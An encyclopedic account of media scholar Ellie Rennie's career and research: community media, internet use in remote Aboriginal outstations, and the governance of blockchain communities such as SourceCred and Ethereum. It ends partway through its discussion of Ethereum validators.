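# Ellie Rennie: career and research, from community media to blockchain and AI governance

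## Posts, research centres and funding

Ellie Rennie is an Australian media and technology scholar and a professor at RMIT University in Melbourne. Her early work was on community media, which are radio, television and other media that non-profit groups run, largely with volunteers, and keep open to public participation. She then turned to digital inclusion, meaning whether people can get, afford and use the internet and digital devices, and spent several years studying internet use in remote Aboriginal communities. Since the late 2010s she has studied blockchains and the groups that govern them, and more recently how organisations govern the knowledge that AI systems draw on. Her five books run from *Community Media: A Global Introduction* (2006) to *Wi-Fi*, which she wrote with Julian Thomas and Rowan Wilken.

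The Australian Research Council (ARC), the government agency that awards competitive grants to university researchers, has funded much of this work. Several of the titles in her biographies come from ARC programmes, and some of them look alike but mean different things.

### Swinburne University

By 2008 Rennie was working on media policy and community communication at the Institute for Social Research at Swinburne University in Melbourne. She was a research fellow there and at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Creative Industries and Innovation, according to the *Ellie Rennie* page on APO, an online library of Australian policy research.

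In mid-2008 she began work on "The Reinvention of Indigenous Media: Innovation, Expansion and Social Development", which the ARC's Discovery programme supported for three years. Griffith Review's contributor biography, *Ellie Rennie*, marks the award "APD", the ARC's abbreviation for an Australian Postdoctoral Fellowship. She was also an associate researcher on Youthworx, a community programme that used media work to reach marginalised young people. Swinburne researchers followed the programme from 2005 to 2013.

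Rennie became associate professor and deputy director of the institute, holding both positions around 2016 and 2017. At that time, according to the Wheeler Centre's *Ellie Rennie* biography, she was Chief Investigator (the ARC's term for a researcher responsible for a grant) of "The Dynamics of Digital Inclusion". The project was funded by an ARC Linkage grant, which pairs a university with an outside partner, in this case One Education. In the same period she led a project with the telecommunications company Telstra on cyber safety in remote Aboriginal communities and extended her work on digital inclusion to remote parts of Sarawak, in Malaysian Borneo.

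Rennie was interested in blockchain before she moved to RMIT. The Adelaide Festival of Ideas' page *Assoc Prof Ellie Rennie* described her as Swinburne's deputy director and listed her recent subject as "automated governance through blockchain technology".

### The move to RMIT

Rennie moved to RMIT between 2016 and early 2020, probably before October 2019. The ARC approved her next large grant on 17 October 2019 and lists RMIT as the recipient. ADM+S's *Ellie Rennie* profile, which dates from before that grant began, lists her as a Principal Research Fellow at RMIT. She was still an associate professor in her first years there, but was a professor by October 2022, when she spoke at Devcon, a conference for developers of the Ethereum blockchain.

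She joined two research centres at RMIT, one for a method and the other for a technology.

Rennie's approach, digital ethnography, came from the Digital Ethnography Research Centre. Ethnography is the study of a group by taking part in its life and observing it, usually over months or years. Digital ethnography applies this to what people do online, so a researcher may spend much of the fieldwork in chat channels, forums and video calls. The centre defines the term broadly, as an approach not limited to any single method, and asks its members for empirical material set in its social and historical context.

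Larissa Hjorth and Heather Horst founded the centre within RMIT's School of Media and Communication in 2012, though Hjorth's staff biography dates it to 2011. Its researchers study digital media in everyday life for governments, companies and community groups. According to RMIT University's *Digital Ethnography Research Centre* page, the centre has more than forty doctoral students and four laboratories, whose subjects include mobile media, online hostility and disinformation, and news and AI.

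Rennie was a co-director of this centre in the early 2020s. AFTRS, the national film, television and radio school, lists her as co-director in its speaker biography *Ellie Rennie*, which also mentions a 2020–2025 fellowship and still describes her as an associate professor. Tania Lewis, another RMIT professor, dates her own directorship to 2018–2022, so their terms probably overlapped. Rob Cover now directs the centre, and RMIT University's *People* page for it did not list Rennie among the leaders in May 2026.

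The focus on blockchain came from the RMIT Blockchain Innovation Hub. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers that agree on each new entry without a central operator. Bitcoin, which began in 2009, uses one to track who holds its digital currency. Ethereum added a programming layer that allows "smart contracts", agreements written in code that carry out transactions automatically once their conditions are met.

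RMIT opened the Hub in September 2017 and described it as the world's first research centre on the social science of blockchain. The economist Jason Potts, later Rennie's co-author, led it from the School of Economics, Finance and Marketing. Glanz (2017), in *World’s first research centre on social science of blockchain*, listed its tasks as researching the technology's economic, cultural and social effects, working with industry, measuring the blockchain economy, and advising government. The Hub also taught, and in 2018 RMIT launched a short course on blockchain strategy, the first at an Australian university.

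In February 2020 the university put A$6 million into the Hub, part of it for a business laboratory that drew on law, economics and sociology. The announcement, *RMIT continues leadership in blockchain*, shows that the university expected the technology to spread through the economy and wanted Australian firms and students to be ready. The Hub therefore had a commercial purpose as well as a scholarly one, which is relevant when assessing its research.

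### The Future Fellowship

Rennie's largest individual grant, which linked the two centres, was an ARC Future Fellowship for "Cooperation through Code: The social outcomes of blockchain technology". Future Fellowships support mid-career researchers for several years on one project. The grant record, Australian Research Council's *Cooperation through Code* (2019), lists A$927,662 (about A$185,500 a year) for a term from 20 May 2020 to 19 May 2025. The original term was 17 October 2019 to 30 June 2023. The record lists three variations to the grant, one in April 2020 and two in the second half of 2021.

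The plan was to study what happens when organisations use distributed ledgers, the wider family of shared records to which blockchains belong, for compliance, registries and regulation. Rennie wanted to know whether the technology improved on the systems it replaced, and how it changed the way government bodies coordinate with organisations outside government. RMIT University gave the project four aims:

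- to advance the understanding of distributed ledgers in the social sciences and humanities;
- to assess how they help or hinder cooperation between government and non-government bodies;
- to work out how the way people govern a ledger affects who is included and who is left out;
- to find out whether ledgers alter accountability and risk for civil society organisations.

The project used ethnography, code analysis and reverse engineering, which means working out how a system operates by taking the finished product apart. Rennie was its Chief Investigator.

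In practice her attention moved from government registries towards groups that govern themselves. *Toward a Participatory Digital Ethnography of Blockchain Governance* (2022), by Rennie, Zargham and colleagues, is about communities that run blockchain infrastructure through a mixture of smart contracts, discussion and voting. Later descriptions of her research include "validator governance" and no longer mention compliance or registries. Validators are participants who deposit money and run the software that proposes and checks new entries on a blockchain such as Ethereum.

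### The automated decision-making centre

As the fellowship was starting, RMIT became the host of a much larger project, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). Its researchers, from the humanities, social sciences and computing, study how institutions can use automated decisions responsibly, ethically and inclusively. Rennie, who studies blockchains, belongs to the centre because it defines "automated decision-making" to include technologies "from machine learning to the blockchain", according to RMIT University's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* page. The director is Julian Thomas, Rennie's co-author on *Wi-Fi*.

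The federal government announced the centre in October 2019. According to UNSW Sydney (2019), one of the member universities, the government promised A$31.8 million over seven years, and universities and partner organisations pledged another A$39.3 million in money and in kind, for a total of A$71.1 million. The partners included Google Australia, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, the Australian Red Cross and Volvo. The centre began in 2020 and has funding until 2027. Besides RMIT, it has branches, which it calls nodes, at eight other Australian universities. It was not officially launched until 7 December 2021 (Dela Cruz, 2021, *Australian Research Council officially launches the ARC Centre of Excellence*).

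Rennie is an Associate Investigator at the RMIT node of ADM+S, a rank below Chief Investigator. Chief Investigators "lead and drive" the centre's research programs and focus areas, according to ADM+S's *Chief Investigators* page, while Associate Investigators "lead and contribute to" them, according to its *Associate Investigators* page. Rennie co-leads a project with Potts on how organisations use automated knowledge. ADM+S's *The Use of Automated Knowledge in Organisations Project* page lists Potts as a Chief Investigator and Rennie as an Associate Investigator. Rennie was Chief Investigator of her own fellowship and of the earlier Linkage project, but those were grant titles, not ranks at ADM+S.

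### Metagov

Outside the university system, Rennie is also affiliated with Metagov, a non-profit research network registered in the United States. Its members study online self-governance and build tools for it. Metagov grew out of "Governing Virtual Worlds", a Harvard Law School seminar taught by Lawrence Lessig. Joshua Tan, the teaching assistant, and Louis Kang, a guest lecturer, proposed the network to Lessig and others in 2019, and it became an independent organisation in January 2020.

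The name comes from "metagovernance". The founders observed that people in an online game, a social network or a blockchain project can set up their own institutions only as far as the platform's design allows. They used the word to describe how that design widens or narrows what users can set up and governs how the resulting institutions deal with one another.

The network's interests include decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that make or carry out some of their decisions through rules on a blockchain. For example, members might vote to spend from a common fund, and a smart contract then releases the money without a treasurer. People still argue, draft proposals and persuade one another outside the code, and an ethnographer can study these activities. According to Devcon's *Ellie Rennie* page, Rennie ran an hour-long workshop on open problems in "DAO science" at Devcon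 in October 2022 with Tan and Eugene Leventhal, who was then on Metagov's staff. Tan was also one of her co-authors on the 2022 paper about blockchain governance.

She is now a Research Director at Metagov, which is headed by an executive director, a post Liz Barry has held since 2024. Metagov divides its activities into community, research and operations, and places the Research Directors "and their grant-funded projects" at the base of the research part. The directors coordinate their projects at a monthly online meeting that other people may observe. Most have their main job elsewhere. Metagov's *People* directory listed eleven Research Directors in January 2025, including Lessig at Harvard and Seth Frey at the University of California, Davis.

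That directory still listed Rennie as a "Contributor". An RMIT profile from around May 2025, when her fellowship ended, lists her as a Research Director, so she probably took up the post in early 2025, unless the directory was out of date. RMIT is also one of Metagov's many financial supporters.

### Present position

In November 2026 Rennie was a part-time professor in RMIT's School of Media and Communication. She could not take on new research students because she was part-time, according to RMIT University's *Ellie Rennie* page that month. She was still an Associate Investigator at ADM+S and a Research Director at Metagov. The description of her research now also included stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers try to hold them at a fixed price, usually one US dollar.

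An older version of RMIT University's profile, *Ellie Rennie*, was still in circulation in June 2026. It described her as an ARC Future Fellow and Principal Research Fellow with ties to both the Blockchain Innovation Hub and the Digital Ethnography Research Centre, and as open to new research students. The ARC fellowship had ended more than a year earlier. The profile also listed her as serving on the expert panel of Australia's First Nations Digital Inclusion Advisory Group. By November the university had removed that line and put her work on remote Indigenous communities in the past tense.

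The list of student projects she supervises also changed between the two versions. The older profile lists a thesis called "An Ethnography of Blockchain Communities", which began on 1 March 2023. The newer one lists "Knowledge Organisation as Governance" with the same starting date, and this is almost certainly the same thesis under a new title.

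## Community media and internet use in remote Aboriginal communities

Rennie first studied community media, which differ from other broadcasting in who owns and runs them. A public broadcaster such as the Australian Broadcasting Corporation spends government money on professional programmes for the whole country. A commercial broadcaster sells advertising or subscriptions and answers to its owners. At a community station, the volunteers who make the programmes also help run the group that owns the station.

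Rennie does not consider a service to be community media unless its community governs it. In a 2006 review of a book by the media scholar Kevin Howley, she objected to his including VICNET, a computer network at the State Library of Victoria, among his examples. She argued that VICNET was a government initiative that offered community groups little more than space for publicity. It lacked community governance, not-for-profit status and creative work led by the users, all of which she considered crucial.

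Rennie's own book of that year, *Community Media*, sets out the ideals behind the case for such stations, with chapters on community, access and free speech, quality, diversity, development and self-representation. Access and free speech concern who gets to speak, since frequencies are scarce and governments license them. Quality is awkward for community stations because a station that puts beginners on air cannot promise the polish of a public broadcaster. The case for diversity is that volunteers will make programmes for audiences too small to interest advertisers. Development means using local media to improve conditions in poor places, and self-representation means that people describe their own lives instead of leaving that to professionals.

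The book argued that community media's time had come, because changes in how people used and took part in media were making all media more like community media. In *Community Media in the Prosumer Era*, Rennie (2007) restated this argument but also saw a danger in the resemblance. Since anyone could publish on YouTube, MySpace and Facebook, governments could reasonably ask why community stations still needed public resources.

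### SYN

Rennie looked for an answer at SYN, the Student Youth Network, a Melbourne radio station run by and for people under 26. More than 5,000 young people had taken part since it began broadcasting full-time across the city in 2003. She took part in the station's activities for eighteen months, followed its members' online discussions, held a focus group and examined Australian broadcasting policy.

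Rennie studied convergence, the merging of old and new media. She preferred the American scholar Henry Jenkins's account of it as a cultural change in which audiences make their own connections between media, whereas most broadcasters took it to mean putting the same content on several platforms. At SYN, most producers wanted to concentrate on one medium at a time, though many seemed likely to try another later. Convergence there usually meant that different people made different things within the same organisation and social world.

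Rennie called SYN an "open source organisation". Anyone may read, copy and improve the code of open-source software, and she applied the idea to SYN's governance as well as its technology. The programme schedule rotated, and nobody could hold a slot for more than two consecutive blocks, so there was always room for newcomers. Volunteers had spent five years building and improving the station's own software for playing programmes and managing members. Meanwhile, a commercial company was building a new website with a large health-promotion grant, and the project had caused a great deal of frustration. Volunteers had put up an interim site quickly and cheaply.

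She concluded that convergence works best when the technology is simple and the organisation is flexible and open. She also argued, contrary to common belief, that most amateur media online is not community media, because it gives users no part in running the organisation, and that online media needs funding and does not spring up naturally. Australia's funding and representative bodies for community broadcasting left out online groups, and she proposed widening their scope to all community media.

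The evidence for the open source idea comes from one station, SYN. As Rennie acknowledged, SYN had access to RMIT's server and youth grants, as well as student volunteers with computing skills. The study shows how an open organisation can adapt, but not that openness would help a station without those advantages adapt.

Rennie wrote about the station again in her book *Life of SYN: A Story of the Digital Generation* (2011). *Using Media for Social Innovation* (2018), which she wrote with Aneta Podkalicka, is about projects that use media to tackle social problems, the kind of work she had seen at Youthworx.

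### The Home Internet Project

In 2009, while living in Alice Springs, Rennie began to look at places that had almost none of the computers, bandwidth and peer help available to SYN's members. She worked with Andrew Crouch of the Centre for Appropriate Technology, an Aboriginal non-profit organisation that develops equipment for remote communities. At the 2011 census, fewer than four in ten Indigenous households in remote Australia had the internet at home, compared with more than eight in ten Australian households overall. In the Barkly region of the Northern Territory, outside the town of Tennant Creek, the figure was below one in ten.

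Swinburne University and the Centre for Appropriate Technology ran the Home Internet Project from 2010 to 2014 with the Central Land Council, which represents traditional landowners, and a national telecommunications consumer body. *Internet on the Outstation* (Rennie, Hogan and colleagues, 2016) gives the full account. An outstation is a small community on Aboriginal land where Aboriginal families live because of an ancestral connection to the place. The project worked with three outstations: Kwale Kwale, near Alice Springs, with 12 to 15 permanent residents; Mungalawurru, about 80 kilometres from Tennant Creek, with about 22; and Imangara, about 200 kilometres from Tennant Creek, with about 80.

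Official policy at the time favoured shared computer rooms. Planners thought them cheaper and better suited to what one government report described as a "generally-communal lifestyle". But only communities of more than 300 people could apply for the funding, so outstations got none. The researchers decided to try the ordinary arrangement, with a computer and internet connection in the house.

The researchers first talked to 48 residents, about half the adults. Six in ten adults had never used the internet, and some older people asked what the word meant. In mid-2011 the team installed twenty computers with free satellite internet, and for about two years the Centre for Appropriate Technology repaired the equipment and taught people to use it. The researchers visited each community for a day or two roughly every six weeks. In late 2013 the free service ended, and households could pay for their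 own connection under a subsidised government scheme. For comparison, the team studied two larger communities, Papunya and Ali Curung. Papunya had a shared computer room, and Ali Curung had mobile coverage.

On average, seventeen of the twenty computers were still working at the end of the first year, and only two disappeared in 25 months, although sceptics had expected heat, dust, dogs and overcrowding to destroy them or relatives to take them. The computers did break down often. An appendix lists 22 failures over the 25 months, compared with about 3.5 for the same number of office computers, and the team repaired fourteen. Home computers could therefore last on an outstation with regular visits from a technician who charged nothing.

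The sharing that planners expected hardly happened. Most households wanted their own computer and kept it for the immediate family. At Kwale Kwale the satellite equipment stood in a communal shed that ran on prepaid electricity, and the connection kept failing because nobody regularly bought the power cards. At Papunya, young men dominated the main computer room, and women needed a separate space.

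Before the trial, only one of the 24 houses had an internet connection. Its occupant, at Kwale Kwale, had taped a mobile modem to a pole on the roof, and the other residents had not noticed. Rennie and colleagues give conflicting figures for the end of the trial. They write in one chapter that fifteen households were paying for satellite internet four years later, but list ten with a connection in early 2014 in an appendix. Either number is a large rise, but not all the connections lasted. During the first six months, about half the computer owners had trouble keeping enough money in the bank for the monthly payment, and some lost their connection. By early 2016, very few of the desktop computers were still in use. Two women at Imangara were paying for internet they could not use because their computers had broken.

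People used the internet mainly for music, videos, social networking, shopping, banking and checking welfare payments. Being able to check a payment before a long drive to town gave residents some independence from storekeepers and officials. The researchers did not find that internet use reduced poverty or other disadvantages, and the online health and education services that might have helped did not yet exist.

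### Why whole communities stayed offline

Satellite internet was available to every outstation, and the government subsidised it, including the installation. *Internet on the Outstation* is about why entire communities still went without it.

Rennie and colleagues thought that social exclusion did not fully explain digital exclusion, because similar communities had very different rates of internet use. Most research on the digital divide links internet use to income and education, and holds that people are shut out of the internet for the same reasons they are shut out of work, schooling and services. If this fully explained internet use, governments would have to fix poverty first. Ali Curung is about 30 kilometres from Imangara and had a similar social and economic profile. Nobody in Imangara had the internet at home in 2010. When the team interviewed 85 people in Ali Curung in late 2013,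 73% were using the internet, mostly on mobile phones.

Price did not explain the difference. Satellite internet was cheaper than mobile internet, yet no household interviewed in Ali Curung had it. All 45 people who were paying for internet bought prepaid mobile credit, which the local store sold.

Rennie (2015), in *Demic Deal-Breakers and the Statistical Imaginary of the Digital Divide*, offered an explanation in two parts, one about individuals and one about groups. The first part comes from economics and is called "characteristic filtering". Buyers set a requirement and reject anything that fails it, however good it is otherwise. The missing feature is a deal-breaker, and buyers who can't find a product that has it buy nothing. In the standard account, by contrast, buyers trade one feature against another and will accept an awkward contract if the price is low enough.

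Satellite internet failed because of how it was set up and billed. To get connected, a customer had to register online, prove permanent residence, compare providers, return signed forms and arrange a visit from an installer. Often the whole community shared one unreliable payphone. Crouch needed thirty phone calls to arrange a connection from an office in Alice Springs. The provider then charged customers monthly by direct debit, but wages and welfare payments arrived fortnightly. Many accounts were empty within days because people shopped for relatives or shared money with them. The provider's prepaid plan required six months' payment in advance.

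The second part explains why the choice spreads to everyone. John Hartley and Jason Potts use the word "deme" for a "we"-group whose shared culture lets its members cooperate and make knowledge. (Rennie later used the idea to explain Ethereum.) Members of a deme learn from one another what is worth the trouble of having. If the people most likely to try the internet first decide against it, their relatives and neighbours never see it used and may not know they could have it, as was the case on the outstations in 2010. The book also draws on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's idea that new information tends to come from acquaintances, because close friends and family already know the same things. People on a small outstation with no youth worker or media centre have few such acquaintances. One deal-breaker can therefore keep a whole community offline, while a nearby community that can buy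 prepaid credit goes online within a few years.

### Cost, skills and infrastructure

Cost is the obvious rival explanation, and it probably mattered more than the deal-breaker argument implies. Residents ranked it as the greatest barrier in 2010, and it was again the main barrier when they had to pay for themselves. The satellite plans they chose cost about A$35 to A$40 a month, and Rennie and colleagues concluded that how people paid was more of a problem than how much they paid. One woman at Mungalawurru kept her connection and was much happier once she could pay by cheque. But people in Ali Curung regularly went offline when their credit ran out. Comparing the prices of the two services also leaves out equipment. The trial gave people computers, but a family buying satellite internet for itself would need a device to use at home, and a mobile phone is useful for more than the internet.

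Lack of skills is a weaker rival explanation, because the argument already holds that people with no experience of computers depend on someone they know to show them. Residents learned readily enough when someone taught them at home, usually one to one. Dealing with the provider was harder. A few months after the free service ended, the provider changed customers' email passwords for security and sent them a letter telling them to phone for new ones. Even one of the most confident residents could not make sense of the letter.

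Infrastructure is the most serious rival explanation. At the 2011 census, in the southern half of the Northern Territory, at least 40% of Indigenous households in places with mobile coverage had an internet connection. In places without coverage the figure was 4%, or 7% including three large districts with patchy reception. In *Home Internet in Remote Indigenous Communities*, Rennie, Thomas and colleagues (2015) took this contrast as evidence that social exclusion does not necessarily cause digital exclusion. But the contrast also fits a simpler explanation, that mobile coverage is better infrastructure for people who move around a lot, because a phone needs no installer and works in town as well as at home. The places with coverage also included Alice Springs and Tennant Creek, which have shops and services that outstations lack.

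Telling the two explanations apart would have required someone to sell satellite internet on the outstations in small prepaid amounts. The researchers suggested this, but providers said it was impossible because of how they bought capacity from the national wholesaler. It is therefore reasonable to infer from what people bought and what went wrong that billing was the decisive obstacle, but nobody has tested this directly.

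Another weakness of the comparison is that it sets Imangara in 2010 against Ali Curung in 2013, when about two-thirds of internet users there had started within the previous three years. Rennie and colleagues accept that use in Ali Curung was probably much lower in 2010. They still doubt that Imangara would have caught up without help, but there was no similar outstation without a trial to compare it with.

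The part of the theory about groups has the least evidence. Rennie and her five co-authors could not agree on how much cultural norms mattered compared with practical obstacles, such as having no phone to ring the provider. They saw much less sharing and helping between households than they had expected, even when computers were widespread in the community. If knowledge travels mainly within families, the relevant deme may be smaller than the outstation.

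The researchers did not claim that results from three outstations could predict what would happen elsewhere. Small trials are better for showing how something works and for disproving generalisations, and this one disproved the claim that Aboriginal households do not want, or cannot keep, the internet at home. It cannot show how many households would take up the internet without free computers, a technician and researchers to deal with the provider.

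### What has changed since

Later surveys by a team that includes Julian Thomas show much more internet use. The team visited twelve remote First Nations communities between 2022 and 2024 for the Mapping the Digital Gap project. Over those years, daily internet use rose from 44% to 62%, and the share of people not online fell from 20% to 14%, according to RMIT University's *First Nations Australians twice as likely to be digitally excluded*. Among other Australians, 95% go online daily and 2% are not online.

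RMIT University's *Internet use grows in remote First Nations communities* reports that 99% of mobile users in the 2024 survey relied on prepaid services, and that low and unreliable incomes kept people from taking better-value monthly plans. This supports what Rennie and her colleagues saw in Ali Curung. But close to 70% of respondents had cut back on essentials or made other sacrifices to afford the internet, up from 40% in 2022, so cost is now a heavy burden even for people who can pay the way they prefer. Household computer ownership fell by 19%, which suggests that the Home Internet Project's desktop computers were a passing stage.

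Infrastructure remains a large part of the problem. About 796 of Australia's 1,505 remote communities and homelands had no mobile service in 2024. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index scores people out of 100 on access, affordability and digital ability. In the remote communities, the gap with other Australians was 42.4 points for access, 19.3 for ability and 11 for affordability. For First Nations people nationally, the access gap is only 12.8 points, slightly less than the affordability gap, according to the index's *First Nations digital inclusion* page. In November 2026, The Queenslander's *Remote television failures driving up internet costs* reported that two-thirds of residents in remote communities were streaming on their phones, which added to their costs.

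*Internet on the Outstation* had suggested community-wide Wi-Fi as another way around the billing problem. An outside organisation would maintain it, and residents could pay in advance, as hotel guests do. Rennie's later book *Wi-Fi* (2021) is a general account of the technology. She also made a podcast, "Disconnect".

Her policy work on remote communications goes back at least to 2015, when she and Potts made a submission to a federal review of regional telecommunications. The submission used remote Indigenous communities as a case study and proposed auctioning the subsidies that pay for basic phone services. She also served on the expert panel of the First Nations Digital Inclusion Advisory Group, which published its first report in October 2023 and a roadmap in December 2024. The government responded to the first report with A$68 million in its 2024–25 budget.

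Much of that money pays for free community Wi-Fi, which households can use without a contract or a bill. According to the Australian Government's *First Nations digital inclusion* page, 23 communities already have it, and up to 53 more should get it by the end of June 2027. The official target was equal digital inclusion by 2026. Help with skills has been slower to arrive. The government could not finalise its 2025 grants for local digital mentors, and it was still assessing a second round of applications after June 2026.

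## How blockchain communities govern themselves

A blockchain community makes its decisions in several places. Someone raises an idea in a chat channel, others argue about it on a forum, programmers turn it into code, and holders of the project's tokens may vote on it. The blockchain publicly records votes and payments, but not the arguments behind them. Many participants use pseudonyms, so a researcher often cannot tell who is speaking or whether two accounts belong to the same person.

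Rennie and colleagues took up this problem in their 2022 paper on method. Researchers could already classify blockchains by their formal rules and recorded votes, but found it harder to observe what happened in discussion forums. The seven authors, who included Michael Zargham of the engineering firm BlockScience, proposed that community members and researchers both use a purpose-built bot to pick out moments of governance in a project's chat. The researchers would then read these alongside the project's software to map its "governance surface", roughly what people can change in the system and how.

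### The Observatory and Telescope

At RMIT, Rennie led the development of the Crypto-Governance Observatory, a tool for studying how blockchain communities govern themselves. She worked with researchers in Paris and at Harvard, Stanford and Oxford. The Observatory is a server on Discord, a chat service popular with blockchain projects, and it has links to the projects' own servers. According to RMIT University, a project typically has one server with many channels. Developers learn how their protocol is performing there, and discussions can lead to a vote by token holders.

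Telescope, the bot that collects messages, works in three steps:

1. A member of a project's server sees a message that seems relevant to governance and flags it.
2. The bot asks the author of the message whether researchers may use it.
3. If the author agrees, the bot stores the text. Otherwise it stores nothing.

Both the author and the project that runs the server have to agree. Researchers later used Telescope alongside KOI, a protocol for sharing knowledge between groups.

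Anyone with an account can read many project channels, and the team could have copied them in full. Asking authors for permission to use each message is fairer to people who were writing for their peers, but the material then includes only messages that members think worth flagging and whose authors agree to share them. In a bitter dispute, one side may agree and the other refuse. Telescope therefore helps researchers find episodes to study, but it is a poor way to measure how common anything is.

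The Observatory's own server has looser terms. Anyone who joins it agrees that researchers may collect, analyse and quote their posts, according to RMIT University's *Crypto-Governance Observatory participant information*. Participants must be over 18 and can withdraw by messaging a bot, but only while the researchers are still collecting data. Those who want to stay anonymous have to choose a Discord handle that does not identify them. At intervals the researchers pick participants at random and thank them with a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique digital item on a blockchain. To be eligible, a participant has to supply an Ethereum wallet address. Anyone can look up an address's transactions, so pseudonymous participants who supply one also let the researchers see their transaction history.

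Rennie has also studied blockchains by taking part in them. She has at times run an Ethereum validator, earning rewards and paying penalties. Nabben and Zargham (2023), two of her co-authors on the method paper, cite her for the idea that ethnographers can become part of the computational systems they study. This involvement can also affect the fieldwork. For example, a bot that invites members to flag one another's messages may well change how members write.

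### SourceCred

Rennie wrote again about SourceCred, the case in the method paper, in *The CredSperiment* (2023). SourceCred was the name of both an open-source program and the community that built it.

Any open project with money has to work out how to pay people nobody hired, and the program was an attempt to solve that problem. Contributors can easily inflate a count of their lines of code, and asking them to rate one another is slow and biased. Dandelion Mané began the program as a side project while working at Google. Juan Benet of Protocol Labs wanted to pay contributors outside his company and had the money to do it, according to *Why SourceCred Failed*, a guide for people who build tools for DAOs.

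Mané adapted PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. SourceCred builds a graph in which contributions are points and the connections between them are lines. It collects data from GitHub, where programmers store code, from Discourse forums, and from Discord. A forum post, for example, passes some of its score, or Cred, to its author, to the post it answers and to any post or person it mentions. SourceCred's *How Cred Works* compares this to water running through creeks between ponds, where a pond's level depends on how many creeks run into it and how large the neighbouring ponds are. A contribution therefore scores highly when other high-scoring contributions connect to it. Each community can adjust the weights to favour what it values.

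Members could not transfer Cred, but the project paid them in a second token, Grain, which they could transfer. Sponsors bought Grain, and this also gave them some influence over Cred scores, according to SourceCred's description of the software.

The community began paying its members this way in August 2019, with $500 in the first week. *credsperiment week 4*, a notebook of one week's calculations, divides the money into a fast part, which rewards the latest week's work, and a slow part, which makes up for past underpayment. To set a target payment per unit of Cred, the notebook adds that week's budget to everything the project has already paid, then divides the sum by all the Cred that members hold. Anyone who has received less than the target for their Cred gets a share of the slow money in proportion to the shortfall.

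Suppose the project has already paid out $900 and has $100 for this week, and its two members hold 100 Cred between them. The target is therefore $10 per Cred. Ana has 60 Cred and has received $500, so she is $100 short. Ben has 40 Cred and has received $400, so he is on target. If the project puts $80 into the slow part, the share originally recommended, Ana gets all of it. The other $20 goes to whoever earned Cred that week. The slow part was meant to make people think about lasting contributions instead of that week's likes. In 2021 the project introduced a new setting and recommended that three-quarters of the money go to recent work.

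*Why SourceCred Failed* credits the experiment with raising engagement and allowing side projects that could not have existed before. But on 28 March 2022 SourceCred announced it was winding down, mainly because its members had lost interest in continuing.

The guide takes its explanation of the failure from an unnamed university researcher who had talked with team members. This may well have been Rennie, who was studying the same community. Members found their scores hard to understand, which made them anxious. They earned more if they publicised their work on Discord, and some thought the system rewarded sociability over improving the product. People who organised meetings or managed projects earned little unless they advertised it. Nobody could be sure of the next week's income, and anyone could turn up and claim a share of the funds.

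Other groups that adopted the software had similar trouble. MakerDAO, which issues the stablecoin Dai, distributed 5,000 Dai a month for forum contributions until 2022. The payments made people enthusiastic but also filled the forum with low-effort posts, and the guide found no clear benefit. At MetaGame, people who worked more had less time to report their work and so earned less. A participant in the forum of the cryptocurrency exchange Bancor objected in *Responding to Christopher Conforti* that such payments attract "well-meaning spam".

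Most of these complaints arose because the software could score only activity recorded on three platforms, which gave people a reason to produce more of it. The developers knew this and were working on an editor for adding contributions such as emotional support. A better editor might have helped the people who organised meetings, but it would not have made anyone's income steadier or kept out people who came only for the money.

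### Contribution systems

In *Contribution Systems*, Rennie and Potts (2024) propose that arrangements like these, which they call contribution systems, are a new class of economic institution. A firm organises production for a purpose through contracts. A contribution system also has a purpose, but people can start work without a contract. Like a market, it is open to anyone, but its members do not trade with one another. In a commons, such as a shared pasture, people pool resources on fairly equal terms. A contribution system also pools resources, but it rewards individuals for what they put in. It has goals but no leaders or owners, and it calculates value without prices. Rennie and Potts call it an "economic platypus" because it shares features with several known types of institution but belongs to none of them.

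Terence Kealey and Martin Ricketts proposed a related idea, the contribution good, in a 2014 model of science. A public good such as street lighting benefits everyone, whether or not they pay. A club good such as a swimming pool benefits only members, and in James Buchanan's 1965 theory the club controls their number at entry. A contribution good benefits everyone to some extent, but contributors benefit more. In *Machine politics*, Rennie (2022) applies this idea to Ethereum, where every user benefits from a secure ledger but only validators collect the rewards for maintaining it.

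She has also applied the idea to art. In a keynote, *Creative contributions to the development of blockchains*, Rennie asked what creative practitioners had done for the blockchain economy, the reverse of the usual question. She argued that their use of NFTs had brought collecting and fandom into technical standards and platform design. In 2022 she published her second report on blockchain and the creative industries for the Australia Council for the Arts, with an audio documentary. For her fellowship, she also made *Mutable*, a single-episode podcast about "web3 in the wild". Web3 is a name for online services that run on blockchains.

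The age of contribution systems depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The practice is older than Ethereum, which launched in 2015. P2P Foundation (2014) described how Sensorica, an open network that develops hardware, used a "value accounting system" to track contributions from a loose and scattered crowd. Rennie and Potts write of "early and new sightings", so they could count Sensorica as an early one.

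A harder problem is that their own most likely examples do not quite fit. SourceCred had sponsors who could sway the scores, and somebody had to choose the weights, so it had leaders of a sort. Grain was worth something only if someone would buy it. Ethereum's validators must obtain 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency) before they start, and they receive rewards in ETH, which has a market price. Contributors do not trade with one another in either system, but neither system could cover its costs without an outside market. An economist might also point out that a published rule that pays anyone who does a certain job is a standing offer, like a bounty, and therefore close to a contract. SourceCred differed from a bounty because it calculated each contribution's value from its connections to other people's work, which Ethereum does not do.

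Calling these systems hybrids is therefore safer than calling them a new class. The category would be more useful if it helped predict which of them last. The two cases suggest that this may depend on whether a system can shut out people who take more than they give. Ethereum has a good way to do this, but SourceCred did not.

### "Machine politics"

Rennie's essay is about how the Ethereum community decides who belongs. It appeared in a volume of *Cultural Science Journal* dated 2022, but she cites papers from 2024 and a web page she consulted in April 2024, so she finished it after the volume's date.

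Her argument begins with how people join Ethereum. The network is permissionless, meaning that anyone who meets the technical conditions can take part without approval. To run a validator, a person deposits, or "stakes", 32 ETH, alone or with others, and keeps an ordinary computer online with up-to-date software. The deposit excludes people who cannot afford it. The network gives each validator an identifier, and an algorithm then selects validators more or less at random to propose new blocks of entries or to vote on blocks that others have proposed.

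A system that anyone can join needs a way to remove people who try to wreck it, and Ethereum uses validators' deposits for this. Validators earn rewards for doing their job and lose money if they are slow or offline. If a validator votes for two competing blocks at once or tries to change the chain's history, the network can destroy its deposit and expel it.

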